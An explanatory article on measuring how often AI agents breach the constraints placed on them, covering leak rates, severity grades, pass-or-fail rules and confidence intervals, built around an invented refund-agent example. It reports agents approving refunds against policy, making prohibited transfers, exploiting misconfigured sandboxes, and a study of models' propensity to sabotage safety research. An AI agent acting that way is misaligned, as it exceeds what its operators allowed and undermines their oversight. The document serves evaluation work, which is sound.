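# Measuring how much prohibited activity gets past constraints on AI agents

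## What a constraint on an agent is and how a breach is counted

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it act. The model itself only produces text. The harness gives it instructions and tools (such as a web search, a file editor or a payments system), carries out the tool calls in its output and feeds back the results. This cycle repeats until the model stops or reaches a cap on steps, time or cost. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps.

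A constraint is a limit that the people using an agent place on what it may do. A breach is an action that a constraint prohibits, whether or not the agent finishes its task. Researchers have begun to measure how often breaches happen, usually as a leak rate, which is the share of attempts at a task, or of chances to break a rule, in which prohibited activity occurs. Ideally, they report a separate rate for each grade of severity. Papers also call the leak rate a violation rate or a misalignment rate. The same set of records can yield a rate of 50 percent, 8 percent or 0.4 percent, depending on what the researcher counts and divides by.

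In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to clear a queue of refund requests. The relevant rule in its instructions is that it must not approve refunds above $200 and must pass those requests to a supervisor. Before deploying the agent, the shop's engineers test it on four scenarios. A scenario is a fixed test situation with a task, an environment and constraints. Here, each scenario is a queue of ten requests. The first queue has no requests above $200, the second has one, the third has two and the fourth has five. A run (also called an episode, trial or trajectory) is one complete attempt at a queue. The engineers do 25 runs of each queue, 100 in all.

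A grader, which can be a program, another language model or a person, then decides which runs contain a breach and how serious each breach is. A program is enough to check a money limit. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, outlines a refund test in which code checks that the amount is no more than 100. The guide also points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together. A leak rate therefore describes that pair, and the same model may have a different rate in another harness.

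### Why two runs of one queue differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, normally by drawing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. The seed is the source of randomness that makes two runs differ, so "many seeds" means many repeated runs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) isolated the variation that comes from the model by using tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, did each of 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1.0. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments (the values the model passes to a tool) scored 0.69. Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict failure at the task. That is less reassuring for a refund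 limit, because the refund amount is an argument. Two runs can look up the same order, call the same approval tool, and differ only in the amount that the rule limits.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the likeliest token, does not eliminate variation between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten for every combination of task and configuration, and found that the success rate at temperature zero still varied between repeats, with standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points in some configurations. They point to floating-point rounding, the way inference software splits and batches its work, and the environment as causes. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences then grew into different strategies.

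Longer runs are harder to reproduce exactly. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if a run contains L sampled decisions, and each has at most a κ chance of coming out the same way twice, then two whole runs match with probability at most κ to the power L. With κ at 0.99 and 200 decisions, that is at most about 13 percent.

The agent's surroundings also vary. Web pages change and tools time out. Customer service tests usually have a second language model play the customer, and its wording differs from run to run. In one such test of airline agents, Kirgis and colleagues found that 8 of 50 tasks had instructions ambiguous enough to cause problems, some of them by leading the simulated customer off the intended path. They also found runs in which a persistent simulated customer persuaded the agent to give a refund or credit against policy. An agent may keep to the $200 limit when a complaint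 is phrased one way and break it when the complaint is phrased another way.

### Limits in words and limits in software

The refund rule is a constraint in words. Such constraints can reach an agent through a user's instruction during the task, the system prompt (standing text that the operator places ahead of the conversation), or a policy document. The wording alone doesn't prevent a breach. The agent breaches the rule when it acts against the text, even if the task turns out well. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives a mild example from a tool that turns prompts and policies into lists of checkable rules. An airline agent cancelled exactly the two bookings it should have and earned full marks for the outcome, but along the way it repeatedly broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

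The exact wording of a rule determines whether borderline cases count as breaches. Suppose the refund agent receives a $300 request and approves two payments of $150. Read literally, the rule has not been broken, because neither refund is above $200. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) addressed this in advance in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. Their simulated bank capped each transfer at $1,000, and its policy also prohibited splitting a payment to stay under the cap. Without such a sentence in the rule, graders will argue about intent after the fact.

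Technical constraints work through software. A permission determines which operations an account can carry out, a sandbox closes off part of a computer, and a network limit restricts which addresses the agent can reach. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared both kinds of constraint on coding agents, using a 278-word rules file and a filter that blocked and logged forbidden requests. Suppose the refund shop's payments software similarly refuses any single refund above $1,000.

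Breaches of a technical constraint can be hard to count. An agent that opens a folder and receives "permission denied" may only have discovered the limit. The refusal is better evidence of an attempted breach if the agent already knew of the limit, from its instructions or from an earlier refusal. Gaps in a barrier also complicate the count. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported no case of a model breaking the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach external resources, but it did find misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of. Whether this second kind of case is a breach depends on whether the constraint is the boundary the engineers intended or the one the software enforced, and a grader cannot decide without a written statement of the intended boundary.

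### Attempted, completed, harmful

Across its 100 test runs, the refund agent issued 12 approvals above $200. The payments software blocked five because they were also above $1,000, and the other seven went through. Four of those seven refunds went to customers whom a supervisor would have paid anyway, and three went to people with no valid claim. The agent therefore made 12 attempts, of which seven were completed breaches and three did harm.

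An attempt requires an action. In *ScopeBench*, a set of security tasks with stated limits, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) count a tool call that crosses the limit even if the target returns an error, but do not count reasoning that leads to no external action. Counting attempts gives the best view of the agent's own behaviour, since completions also depend on the barrier and harm depends partly on luck. Yu and colleagues measured attempts with prohibited transfers blocked and completions with them let through. For one older model, on prompts that required some arithmetic first, the attempt rate was 82 percent and the completion rate was 41 percent. They conclude that measuring only outcomes understates the risk. The distinction between attempts and outcomes is sound, but the gap between the two rates does not show how many attempts the barrier stopped, because there was no barrier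 when completions were measured.

Severity scales refine these steps. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades a run by its worst action, from 0 to 6. Level 0 means no harmful effect, and level 1 means a control blocked an attempt. Level 2 is a reversible effect on the current user alone, and level 3 is an irreversible one. At level 4 the effect reaches another party or shared data, at level 5 the action expands someone's privileges, and level 6 is a chain of harmful actions that escalate. The scale is for agents under attack. It grades the type of effect, so all seven of the shop's completed refunds would probably be level 4, including the four harmless ones.

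Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, mark each unsafe behaviour as planned, attempted, executed or reported to the user, and separately rate its severity as low, medium or high. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, likewise score how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the consequences are when it does. A reported rate can change a lot depending on whether it counts all flagged trials or only those confirmed on review. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), graders flagged 46 of one assistant's 174 trials, or 26 percent. On a full reading of those 46, 15 showed clear harm (9 percent of all trials), 30 were open to dispute and one was a grader's mistake.

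### What to divide by

The refund logs contain 100 runs, 200 requests above the limit and, say, 3,000 tool calls. The 12 prohibited approvals occurred in eight runs, two of the third queue and six of the fourth.

| Unit | Count | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 8 of 100 | 8% | How often does a queue end with at least one breach? |
| Opportunity | 12 of 200 | 6% | When a request above the limit comes up, how often does the agent approve it? |
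| Action | 12 of 3,000 | 0.4% | How much of what the agent does is prohibited? |
| Scenario | 2 of 4 | 50% | In how many of the tested situations did any breach occur? |

The per-run figure can also be split by severity. In three of the eight runs, the payments software refused every prohibited approval. In two, the worst event was a harmless payment, and the other three lost money. So 8 percent of runs contain at least an attempted breach, 5 percent contain a completed breach, and 3 percent contain a harmful one.

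A manager who wants to know how many queues will need cleaning up needs the per-run rate. But that rate depends heavily on what the queues contain. A quarter of the runs used the first queue, which offered no chance of a breach, and adding more queues like it would lower the rate even if the agent didn't change. Counting breaches per opportunity, meaning per point in a run at which a breach was possible, is a steadier way to compare agents on different workloads. *RF-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that searches the radio spectrum, takes this approach to a duty to retry after a failure. It counts only the episodes in which a retry was feasible and finds that the agent neglected the duty in all 132.

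An unfinished run can also look clean because the agent never had an opportunity to breach the constraint. If the refund agent times out after three requests, it may never reach the large ones. *SEAM* (2026) reports close to zero harmful actions for two configurations of commercial models, but does not count this as evidence of greater safety, because more reasoning effort had caused many runs that previously stopped to never finish.

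The per-action rate is useful to someone who must staff or pay for a monitor that checks every call, but it is a poor measure of conduct. If the agent looked up every order several times and made 6,000 calls, its rate would halve with the same 12 breaches. *MetaAct* (2026) uses the per-episode rate as its primary measure in one test environment because the per-action rate is distorted by survivorship, meaning that some runs last longer than others and so supply more of the actions. In its second environment, where runs were capped at 15 steps and action counts were similar throughout, both rates led to the same conclusion.

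The share of runs with a breach depends on the breach rate per opportunity, the number of opportunities per run, and whether breaches are independent. If each of n opportunities has an independent chance p of a breach, a run contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to a guard program that wrongly blocks permitted calls. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested one on 1,709 calls from 114 runs, about 15 per run, and attributes its 67 percent rate of wrongful blocking partly to scoring by whole run. If errors were independent, an error rate of just 7 percent per call would put at least one error in 66 percent of 15-call runs. Breaches are rarely independent, however. In the shop's fourth queue, the agent approved 10 of 125 large requests, or 8 percent. At that rate, independent breaches would have occurred in 34 percent of runs. The actual figure was 24 percent,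 because an agent that has approved one large refund tends to approve another.

Per-scenario figures need the most care, since they grow with the number of runs. The third queue counts as a scenario with a breach because two of its 25 runs had one, but a single run would have had a 92% chance of showing no breach. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of privacy in systems with several users, pools breaches over all runs of a scenario for its violation rates but computes its failure rate run by run, so the two are not directly comparable.

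The numerator also depends on the unit counted. With the filter in place, Dhuri's agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, but the filter blocked 11 requests because one step can contain several. *PROBE* (2026), a method for auditing agents against policies, counts each distinct policy once per episode in its main measures so that one easily triggered rule doesn't inflate the total. By that standard, the refund agent's 12 approvals count as eight findings, one for each run with a breach. Publishing the raw counts for each unit lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

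### Whether an agent can and whether it would

A low leak rate may only mean that the agent was unable to break the constraint. For example, an agent that cannot use the payments tool will not approve any large refunds. Researchers therefore separate capability tests, which measure whether an agent can get past a barrier when told to, from propensity tests, which measure whether it does so without being told. Capability is hardly in question for the $200 rule, since any agent that can approve $150 can approve $300. Both capability and propensity matter for the $1,000 cap in the software.

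Caldwell and colleagues run each task once with no limits, to measure capability, and again in separate runs with the limits stated. They report the two results on separate axes so that weak models do not look safe merely because they never come close to breaking a limit. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) instead removes skill from the comparison, so that only the agent's choice is measured. The agent has two simulated tools that can each do the job. It is explicitly warned against using one, and the other, permitted tool keeps returning errors. But some of the simulated tools stand for abilities the model does not have, so the result describes what it would do if someone gave it the means.

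Such tendencies vary independently of skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, depending on traits such as risk aversion. The UK's AI Security Institute also distinguishes propensity from ability. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) test models' propensity to sabotage safety research, and analyse both their propensity to tell tests from real use and their ability to do so.

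Propensity depends on circumstances in a way that capability does not. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines propensity as the tendency to perform an action under deployment conditions, and argues that the less a deployer knows about those conditions, the more the evaluation must rely on measuring capability. The refund shop cannot foresee everything its customers will write, but it can test capability by ordering the agent to get a $1,500 refund past the payments software and checking whether the software enforces the cap.

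## The case for a graded rate and the case for pass or fail

The refund shop's three per-run figures (8 percent for attempted breaches or worse, 5 percent for completed ones and 3 percent for harmful ones) together form a graded leak rate. For the general definition, let G be the grade of the worst breach in a run, with 0 for a clean run. The leak rate at grade k is

L(k) = P(G ≥ k),

the probability that a run contains a breach of grade k or worse. Chance enters twice, through the draw of a scenario from some distribution and through the seed.

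The rate depends on the mix of scenarios, so the tester has to state the mix. The shop's test used its four queues equally often, and the agent breached the rule in 8 percent of runs of the third and 24 percent of runs of the fourth. Suppose that on ordinary days 70 percent of queues contain no large request, 20 percent contain one, 8 percent contain two and 2 percent contain five. The same agent would then breach the rule in about 1.1 percent of runs.

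The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives only L(1), the ungraded version. If a report gives the full set of L values, a reader who cares only about lost money can look at L(3), and nobody has to decide how many blocked attempts are as bad as one lost payment.

### What severity weights conceal

Many researchers want a single number, so they give each grade a weight and average the results. Rabanser and colleagues weight the worst violation in each task at 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1.0 if high. With these weights, three of the shop's 100 runs score 0.25, two score 0.5 and three score 1.0, for an average of 4.75 percent. A second agent that made blocked attempts in 19 runs and lost no money would also score 4.75 percent.

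The choice of weights also determines which agent looks better on the same logs. If a blocked attempt counts as 0.1, the shop's agent scores 4.3 percent and the second agent 1.9 percent. If it counts as 0.5, the scores are 5.5 and 9.5 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent. But their safety score, which is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations, has the same problem on a smaller scale. That agent scores 0.99, as does one with low-severity violations in 4 percent of tasks. Publishing the two factors separately helps, though average severity can mislead by itself. If the shop's engineers eliminated the three runs with only blocked attempts, average severity among the remaining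 breaches would rise from 0.59 to 0.80, even though the agent had improved.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, explicitly chose to give each run a graded score rather than a pass or fail. They multiply a severity-weighted adherence score by a mix of task completion (70 percent), valid intermediate actions (15 percent) and stability under disturbance (15 percent). Adherence works more like a discount on the score than the safety gate they describe. If the other parts are perfect, an agent that scores 0.9 on adherence and finishes all the work gets the same overall score as one that adheres perfectly and completes six-sevenths of it.

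### Two agents with the same rate

Even agents with the same unweighted leak rate can behave very differently. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 scenarios many times. Agent A breaches a constraint every time in the same five scenarios and never in the other 95. Agent B has a 5 percent chance of breaching a constraint in any run of any scenario. Both have a leak rate of 5 percent. Running each scenario once won't distinguish them, because A produces exactly five breaches and B produces about five. Running each scenario a second time usually will, because A will breach in the same five scenarios again, while B's breaches will probably all be in different scenarios from the first time.

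If a scenario passes only when all 20 runs of it are clean, A passes 95 percent of scenarios, and B passes each one with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

That makes A look much better, and in one respect it is. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when failures fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, engineers can debug those tasks and put guardrails around them. B's failures have no such pattern. However, A's worst scenario has a breach rate of 100 percent, compared with 5 percent for B's. If customers often send A's five bad scenarios, its rate in use could be far above 5 percent, whereas B's would stay at 5 percent for any mix of these scenarios. A report of the mean therefore also needs to show the spread across scenarios, most simply by listing each scenario's rate.

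Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of repeatability by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. If a clean run counts as a success, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.81. An agent that breached a constraint in every run would also score 1.00, so this measure cannot replace the leak rate.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer service tasks for airlines and shops, introduced the rule that all runs must succeed to agent testing. Code generation already had pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a unit test can identify a successful attempt. Yao and colleagues argued that customer service needs reliability and defined pass^k as the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, its estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the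 c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs contributes 0.75 at k = 5 and zero at k = 20.

The strongest model tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61 percent of single attempts on the retail tasks, and on all eight attempts about 25 percent of the time. The second figure would have been about 2 percent if the model had the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, like agent B, and 61 percent if it always succeeded on some tasks and never on the rest, like agent A. So the model could do some tasks nearly every time and was erratic on many others.

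Newer models show the A and B pattern too. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 65.36 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 5 completed 47.53 percent of the tasks on all 20 attempts. The corresponding figure is 25.25 percent for a model with a mean of 65.36 percent, presumably GPT-5.4, according to *The test your agent never took*, a LayerLens company blog post on earlier results from the same benchmark. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test in Southeast Asian languages, expresses the gap between single-attempt and repeated success as pass^k divided by the single-attempt rate. That ratio is 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.39 for the other model.

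All these figures measure task success, but an agent can fail a task without a breach. Most of the failures that Li and colleagues classified came from not recovering after a tool error. An agent can also get full marks despite a breach, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge of their own scoring. *NOMOS* (2026) tests a filter compiled from written policies. Without the filter, 239 retail runs passed the benchmark's scorer, and the paper found violations in 52 of them. It therefore also reports "safe pass^5", which requires all five runs to succeed without a violation. In the airline tasks this was 16 percent without the filter and 32 percent with it.

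The natural counterpart of pass^k for leak rates leaves out task success and counts a scenario as passed only if all k runs are clean. It still leaves out severity, and it depends heavily on k. Agent B passes 77 percent of scenarios at k = 5 but under 1 percent at k = 100. The result also depends on run length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that the τ-bench tasks take only minutes and measures how pass^k falls as tasks get longer.

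### The same dispute in safe reinforcement learning

Researchers who train robots had a similar argument years earlier. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost for unsafe behaviour and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay at or below a threshold d.

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals without entering hazards or hitting fragile objects. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if it includes an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed judging safety during training by the cost rate, the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. They called the choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They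 argued that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and that a rate allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They conceded that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, though the steady one is clearly preferable. The same problem arose with agents A and B, but across scenarios rather than over time.

They also combined the rate with a pass-or-fail verdict. Under their rules, any agent that exceeds d on average ranks below every agent that stays within it, however well it does the task. On a scale where an unconstrained algorithm scores 1, one constrained method kept a return of 0.78 but had an average constraint violation of 0.59. Another kept a return of only 0.24 but ranks higher because its violation was 0.03.

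Later work criticizes the use of an average as the limit. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces such a limit with a condition that must hold at every step, because a policy can satisfy the average while individual runs still violate the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the expected-cost limit but states that it does not guarantee that each run stays within the budget.

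An average can nonetheless bound the share of bad runs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, in an episode of T+1 states. If N of the states are unsafe, the total cost is N − δ, so keeping the expected total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe states at or below δ. Since the chance of at least one unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of them, at most a share δ of runs contains any. The refund shop had 12 prohibited approvals in 100 runs, so at most 12 percent of runs could have contained any; 8 percent did. However, an agent can meet a limit on the share of bad runs and still exceed the limit on average cost. If 5 percent of runs contain ten breaches each and the rest contain none, the average is 0.5 breaches per run.

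### The arguments for pass or fail

A single breach proves that an agent can break a constraint. If a bank's agent sends one customer's records to another, the engineers should close the gap whether it happened once in 20 runs or once in 4,000, because in heavy use the conditions that produced it will probably recur. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, applies this logic within a run. The simulator executes commands that violate safety constraints and records the violation, and restoring a safe state later does not erase the record. A graded rate follows the same principle, because G is the grade of the worst breach in the run.

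If any breach across runs counts as failure, however, the result depends on how many runs the tester does. An agent that breaches a constraint in 0.1 percent of runs has a 98 percent chance of passing a test of 20 runs, a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 and almost no chance of passing 10,000. This gives developers who want a pass a reason to test as little as possible. The rule also can't distinguish between agents once they all fail. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations among the newest models in customer service tasks, and severe violations were rare. Pass-or-fail results would not show that improvement if every model still failed.

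Another argument for pass or fail is that a company must either release an agent or hold it back. Someone has to turn the evidence into a yes or a no, and it may be better for the tester to do so openly than for a manager to make a rough judgment from a percentage. This is a good argument for having a verdict, but the verdict doesn't have to replace the rate, since a company can set a threshold on the rate, as Ray and colleagues did in 2019.

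*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets out such a rule for agents whose behavior varies from run to run. The tester sets a minimum pass rate and computes a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed runs. The verdict is a pass if the whole interval lies at or above the minimum, a fail if it lies entirely below, and inconclusive otherwise. In the paper's example, the minimum is 85 percent and the agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs. The interval starts at about 79 percent after 50 runs and about 83 percent after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it starts just above 85 percent, and the agent passes. The inconclusive verdict is useful because a tester limited to pass or fail would have had to guess after 50 runs.

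Under Bhardwaj's scheme, a set of scenarios fails if any one of them fails. If the required clean rate is 90 percent per scenario, agent A fails because of its five bad scenarios, while agent B passes, given enough runs. This reverses the order under the rule of 20 clean runs. The choice of pass rule therefore determines which kind of agent passes, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell which kind it was.

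A badly designed threshold can hide as much as a weighted mean. *SkillTester* (2026), which checks add-on "skills" for agents, averages pass rates for three groups of security checks. A skill gets "Pass" at 100, "Caution" from 80 to just under 100, and "Risky" below 80. A skill that failed 60 percent of its permission checks but passed every check in the other two groups would average 80 and get "Caution".

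Separate limits for separate grades avoid this. The formal definition in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, allows several cost functions, each with its own threshold. The refund shop could permit attempts in up to 10 percent of runs, completed breaches in up to 2 percent and harmful ones in up to 0.1 percent. Its agent, with rates of 8, 5 and 3 percent, would meet the first limit and exceed the other two. The shop should set these limits before the test, or it will be tempted to choose ones the agent has already met.

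Pass or fail is best suited to harms that nobody should tolerate, however rare. No finite severity weight can express such a prohibition, because enough minor breaches will always add up to the same total as one catastrophe. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a method for training agents under hard constraints, sets the permitted cost to zero for every method it compares against. *ProSh* (2025) makes the opposing case with a small mathematical example. With a permitted expected cost of 0.5, the best policy takes each of two actions half the time, and a strict safety filter would never find that policy because it would block the riskier action. But the example persuades only someone who already accepts an average cost of 0.5, which a deployer would reject for a harm such as leaking medical records.

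Zero is a reasonable limit for such harms, but testers still need to measure how far an agent is from it. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit at zero and still reports each method's probability of safety. Rabanser and colleagues cite a numerical target from aviation, where the US regulator aims for one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The refund shop could block release after a single harmful breach and still publish how many runs it took to find one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports in roughly this way for simulated control tasks. Over 10,000 episodes per method, it gives the share with no violations, the largest single violation, and the result for the worst of ten separately trained copies, so a good average does not hide a rare but extreme event.

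The remaining worry is that readers may take a published rate of 2 percent as an allowance, and the language of the field sometimes encourages that reading. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a self-driving car whose designer picks "the acceptable collision rate" before training and then raises the penalty for collisions until the car meets it. A verdict of "fail" does not suggest that some violations are allowed. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that companies treating a good reliability score as sufficient could use it to justify releasing an agent too early.

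No formula removes this risk, but a tester can make the number harder to dismiss. At a million runs a day, a leak rate of 0.1 percent means about 1,000 runs with a breach every day, and a report can print that count next to the percentage. It can also state that refunds above $200 remain prohibited at any leak rate and that each one still needs an explanation. Withholding the rate would protect readers from complacency only if "pass" made them more careful than "2 percent" does. That seems doubtful, since an agent with a 2 percent leak rate has about a two-in-three chance of completing 20 runs without a breach and passing.

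## How many runs are needed, and what zero breaches show

The refund agent lost money in 3 of its 100 test runs. Another 100 runs of the same queues with the same agent could easily have contained one such run, or six. A measured leak rate is therefore an estimate of the true rate, which is the share that an endless series of runs would give. Readers need to know how far off the estimate might be.

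The usual model for such counts is the binomial distribution. Suppose that each of n runs has the same chance p of a breach and that no run affects another. The chance that exactly x runs contain a breach is then

P(X = x) = n! / (x!(n − x)!) × pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

If p is 3 percent and n is 100, only 23 percent of tests will have exactly three runs with a breach. About 5 percent of tests will have none, and 8 percent will have six or more.

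### Intervals for small counts

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95 percent of repeated tests. The textbook procedure treats the measured rate p̂ = x/n as if it followed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this kind for language model tests. They rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approaches a normal distribution. But for three breaches in 100 runs, the formula gives −0.3 to 6.3 percent, and a rate cannot be negative. For zero breaches it gives zero to zero, which wrongly implies that 100 clean runs prove the agent never breaches its constraints.

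The formula is unreliable because it estimates the spread of possible results from p̂, so when a test happens to record few breaches, the estimated spread shrinks too. The distribution of small counts is also lopsided, since counts can't fall below zero, while the formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve. In any test of 14 or more runs, the lower limit is negative whenever the count is one, two or three.

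Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on 80,000 simulated datasets. With 100 questions, intervals that should have captured the true score 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. That average overstates how well the formula works for breaches, because the simulated true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, while leak rates are usually near zero. If the true rate is 2 percent, 13 percent of 100-run tests contain no breach and produce an interval of zero width. At that rate, the nominal 95 percent interval captures the true rate only about 87 percent of the time.

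Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For leak rates, however, the number of breaches matters more than the number of runs, so 5,000 runs with only two breaches still provide very little data.

Two older methods handle small counts better. The Wilson interval uses the unknown true rate p in the spread, in place of p̂, and solves |p̂ − p| = z√(p(1 − p)/n) for p, where z is 1.96. This is a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the limits:

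[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer breaches would have a 2.5 percent chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. For tests of 100 runs, including the refund agent's three counts, the methods give these intervals in percent:

| Runs with a breach | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
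|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.6 |
| 3 (harmful) | −0.3 to 6.3 | 1.0 to 8.5 | 0.6 to 8.5 |
| 5 (completed or worse) | 0.7 to 9.3 | 2.2 to 11.2 | 1.6 to 11.3 |
| 8 (attempted or worse) | 2.7 to 13.3 | 4.1 to 15.0 | 3.5 to 15.2 |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson to certify control software whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect, because its intervals contain the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level, whatever that rate is and however few the runs. Wilson intervals only come close to that level. The guarantee is worth having for a release decision, and in the table it widens the interval by a few tenths of a point at most.

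GS and colleagues certify a controller only if the upper limit on its failure rate is at or below a threshold set by the buyer. The binomial model needs independent runs, so they restart the simulator from a freshly drawn state before every episode. Agent tests often break this condition. For example, running the same 100 scenarios ten times each does not produce 1,000 independent runs.

### Variation between scenarios and between seeds

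The result of a run depends on both its scenario and its seed. Miller separates the two by writing each score as the average for its scenario plus a random part. For breaches, let pᵢ be the true breach rate in scenario i and p the average over all scenarios. The total variance of a single run then splits exactly:

p(1 − p) = variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The two agents with a 5 percent leak rate in the previous section both have a total variance of 0.0475, but they are opposite extremes in how it divides between scenarios and seeds. Agent A always breaches in the same five scenarios, so all of its variance is between scenarios. Agent B has a 5 percent chance of a breach in every scenario, so all of its variance comes from the seed.

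The share that lies between scenarios is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B, and it also equals the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. With n scenarios and K runs of each, the variance of the measured leak rate is

p(1 − p)/(nK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows because runs of the same scenario tend to be similar. Survey statisticians use it for polls that interview several people in each neighbourhood.

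Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and finds breaches in 30 of the 1,000 runs, a leak rate of 3 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent margin would be 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or ±1.1 percentage points. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The margin is multiplied by the square root of 3.7, or 1.92, which widens it to about ±2.0 points. The 1,000 runs then estimate the rate about as precisely as 270 independent runs would.

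A tester can get this right without knowing ρ. Miller advises averaging the runs of each scenario first, then computing the standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) from those averages. If the 30 breaches are all ten runs of three scenarios, the margin is 3.3 points, the same as for three breaches in 100 single runs. In that case the repeats add no precision, and the Wilson interval of 1.0 to 8.5 percent is the better one to report. If the breaches are in 30 different scenarios, the margin is close to 1 point.

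It is easy to treat all runs as independent by mistake. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends a confidence interval that divides by the total number of runs, but later warns that pooling individual trials in this way breaks the independence assumption.

Their measurements of ρ are more useful. They ran agents up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks. Values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests how well agents find and combine documents. With ten runs per scenario, 0.30 and 0.77 correspond to design effects of 3.7 and 7.9. These are correlations in task success, though, and breaches could be more or less concentrated in a few scenarios.

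A high ρ means that the agent does the same thing each time it meets the same scenario. This makes its behaviour in that scenario easier to predict, but it makes the average over scenarios harder to estimate from a given number of runs. If agents A and B each face 100 scenarios ten times, the 1,000 runs give a far more precise estimate of the leak rate for B, which has the lowest possible ρ, than for A. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a sign of a reliable evaluation and advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if ρ rises too, which confuses the consistency of the agent with the precision of the estimate.

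A tester who estimates ρ should do so separately for each agent, because pooling an agent that rarely breaches its constraints with one that often does would inflate the estimate. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) avoids a similar problem when it uses the same statistic to separate real differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. It computes the statistic task by task, because pooling tasks with different average scores would count those differences as signal and inflate the result.

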